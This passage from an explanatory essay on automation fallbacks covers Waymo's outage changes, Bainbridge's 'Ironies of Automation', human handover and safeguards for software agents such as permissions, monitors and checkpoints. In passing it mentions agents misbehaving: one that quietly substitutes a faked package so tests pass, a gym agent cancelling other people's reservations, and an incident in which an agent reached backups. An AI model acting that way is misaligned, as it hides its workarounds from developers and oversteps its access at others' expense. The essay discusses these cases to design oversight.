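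Waymo responded by making its cars stop less. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut, and Chinmay Jain, a product manager there, told ABC7 News that cars in such a region don't have to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests to remote staff. These changes are reasonable if the cars can judge a dark intersection well, and the 7,000 crossings suggest they usually can. But the changes remove a human check when other drivers may behave erratically. Neither Waymo nor the city has published figures showing how many crashes the waiting prevented, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the old rule did more harm than good.

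### Handing control to a person

Remote staff and safety drivers are fallbacks too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people often do this job badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice. People also can't watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour.

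Bainbridge added that automation can hide problems that a person will eventually have to handle. Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft and the autopilot keeps the wings level by pushing the controls further to one side. The flight feels steady to the pilots until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. They then have seconds to get control of a badly unbalanced aircraft, without having seen the problem develop. Operators in manually controlled plants, Bainbridge noted, used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden handover leaves no time for that.

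"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and warns that gradual loss of performance makes failures harder to notice. This supports halting rather than compensating silently, but compensation often keeps people safe. A designer can keep the compensation and make it visible, for example with a warning when the autopilot has used half of its available force.

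Whether a person can serve as the fallback also depends on how quickly they must act. Torres-Pomales notes that a human operator may be able to restore slow-changing functions, while fast ones need automatic recovery. In the braking example, a human reaction time of 5 seconds more than triples the required distance. A remote employee has an easier job if they only have to confirm that a stationary car may proceed, but this works only if someone answers the request.

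### What carries over to software agents

Like Bainbridge's autopilot, an agent that installs a substitute for a missing package compensates for a problem, and the developer sees only that the tests pass. A monitor outside the agent could report each workaround or stop the agent before it acts.

The Simplex arrangement suits learned agents best where a trusted program can check the result. *GURU* uses it for engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, validated programs such as orbit calculators form the trusted level, and a set of rules determines which to use. A learned agent can then get an orbit wrong without its error steering a spacecraft. But no validated program can determine whether an email is tactful or a business plan reflects what the user wanted.

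For general-purpose agents, all three requirements are harder to meet. Software can count deleted records or money spent, but many unwanted actions can't be measured that way. The gym agent cancelled other people's reservations through commands that might have been proper for a receptionist. A rule that an agent may cancel only its own user's bookings would have stopped it, if someone had thought of it. The fallback can be as simple as refusing a command. The safe state is less clear, because stopping partway through a job may be worse than finishing it. Suppose an agent is moving a shop to a new payment service and has already switched off the old one. If a monitor halts it there, the shop can't take payments.

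**Restricting the domain.** Developers could restrict an agent to a list of permitted jobs, tools, accounts and spending, similar to a car's operational design domain. Testing the agent on those jobs would then give some indication of how it will perform later. Permissions, such as read-only access to a database, can enforce much of the list without relying on the agent's judgment.

A list of permitted tasks also blocks work that the machine would have done correctly. The general machine in the earlier example received 500 unforeseen tasks, completed 475 and got 25 wrong. Suppose its owners permit only 300 of them, and errors are equally common among the permitted and excluded tasks. They avoid 10 errors but lose 190 completed tasks and gain 200 halts. If a completed task has value b and a halt does harm c, the restriction is worthwhile only if the average error it avoids does more harm than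 19b + 20c. The restriction is much easier to justify if the excluded tasks are the ones whose errors do the most harm, such as those that involve payments or medical records.

Domains for software are also more likely to have gaps than domains for cars. A freeway ban covers every freeway, but an agent with permission to run programs can do almost anything a computer can do. Tighter permissions close these gaps but block more legitimate work, and users who find them irritating may switch to an agent with fewer limits.

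**Reversible actions and checkpoints.** Developers can also accept that an agent will make errors and make those errors easy to undo. *Safety* lists undoable actions among the standard ways to reduce hazards. A system can move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, or have the agent work on a copy until someone approves the result. It can also save checkpoints, which are complete records of a state that people can restore. A checkpoint provides the safe state that software often lacks. In the shop example, a monitor could halt the agent and switch the old payment service back on.

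Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also makes better use of human attention. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and 10 of them are irreversible, a person can manage to review those 10, but would probably stop reading the requests if they had to approve all 200, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

The best interval between checkpoints depends on how long each one takes to save and how often errors occur. Suppose saving takes a minute, and an error sends the agent back to the last checkpoint every 200 minutes on average. With a checkpoint every T minutes, saving takes 1/T of the time. Each error loses about T/2 minutes of work, so lost work takes about T/400 of the time. The total is lowest at T = 20, where saving and lost work each take 5 percent, or 10 percent together. It rises to about 21 percent with a checkpoint every 5 minutes and 26 percent with one every 100 minutes.

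This calculation assumes that someone notices each error immediately. If a developer discovers a faked package after three weeks, every checkpoint from those weeks contains it, and returning to an older one also discards three weeks of good work. Keeping old checkpoints can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. The checkpoints also have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups in the April 2026 incident.

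Many actions outside the agent's own system can't be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email, and a broker can't simply cancel 4 million trades. A delay before such actions take effect gives people time to intervene. But a ten-minute delay on every message would make an agent useless for a live conversation, and on a stock exchange the price would have moved before the trade went through.
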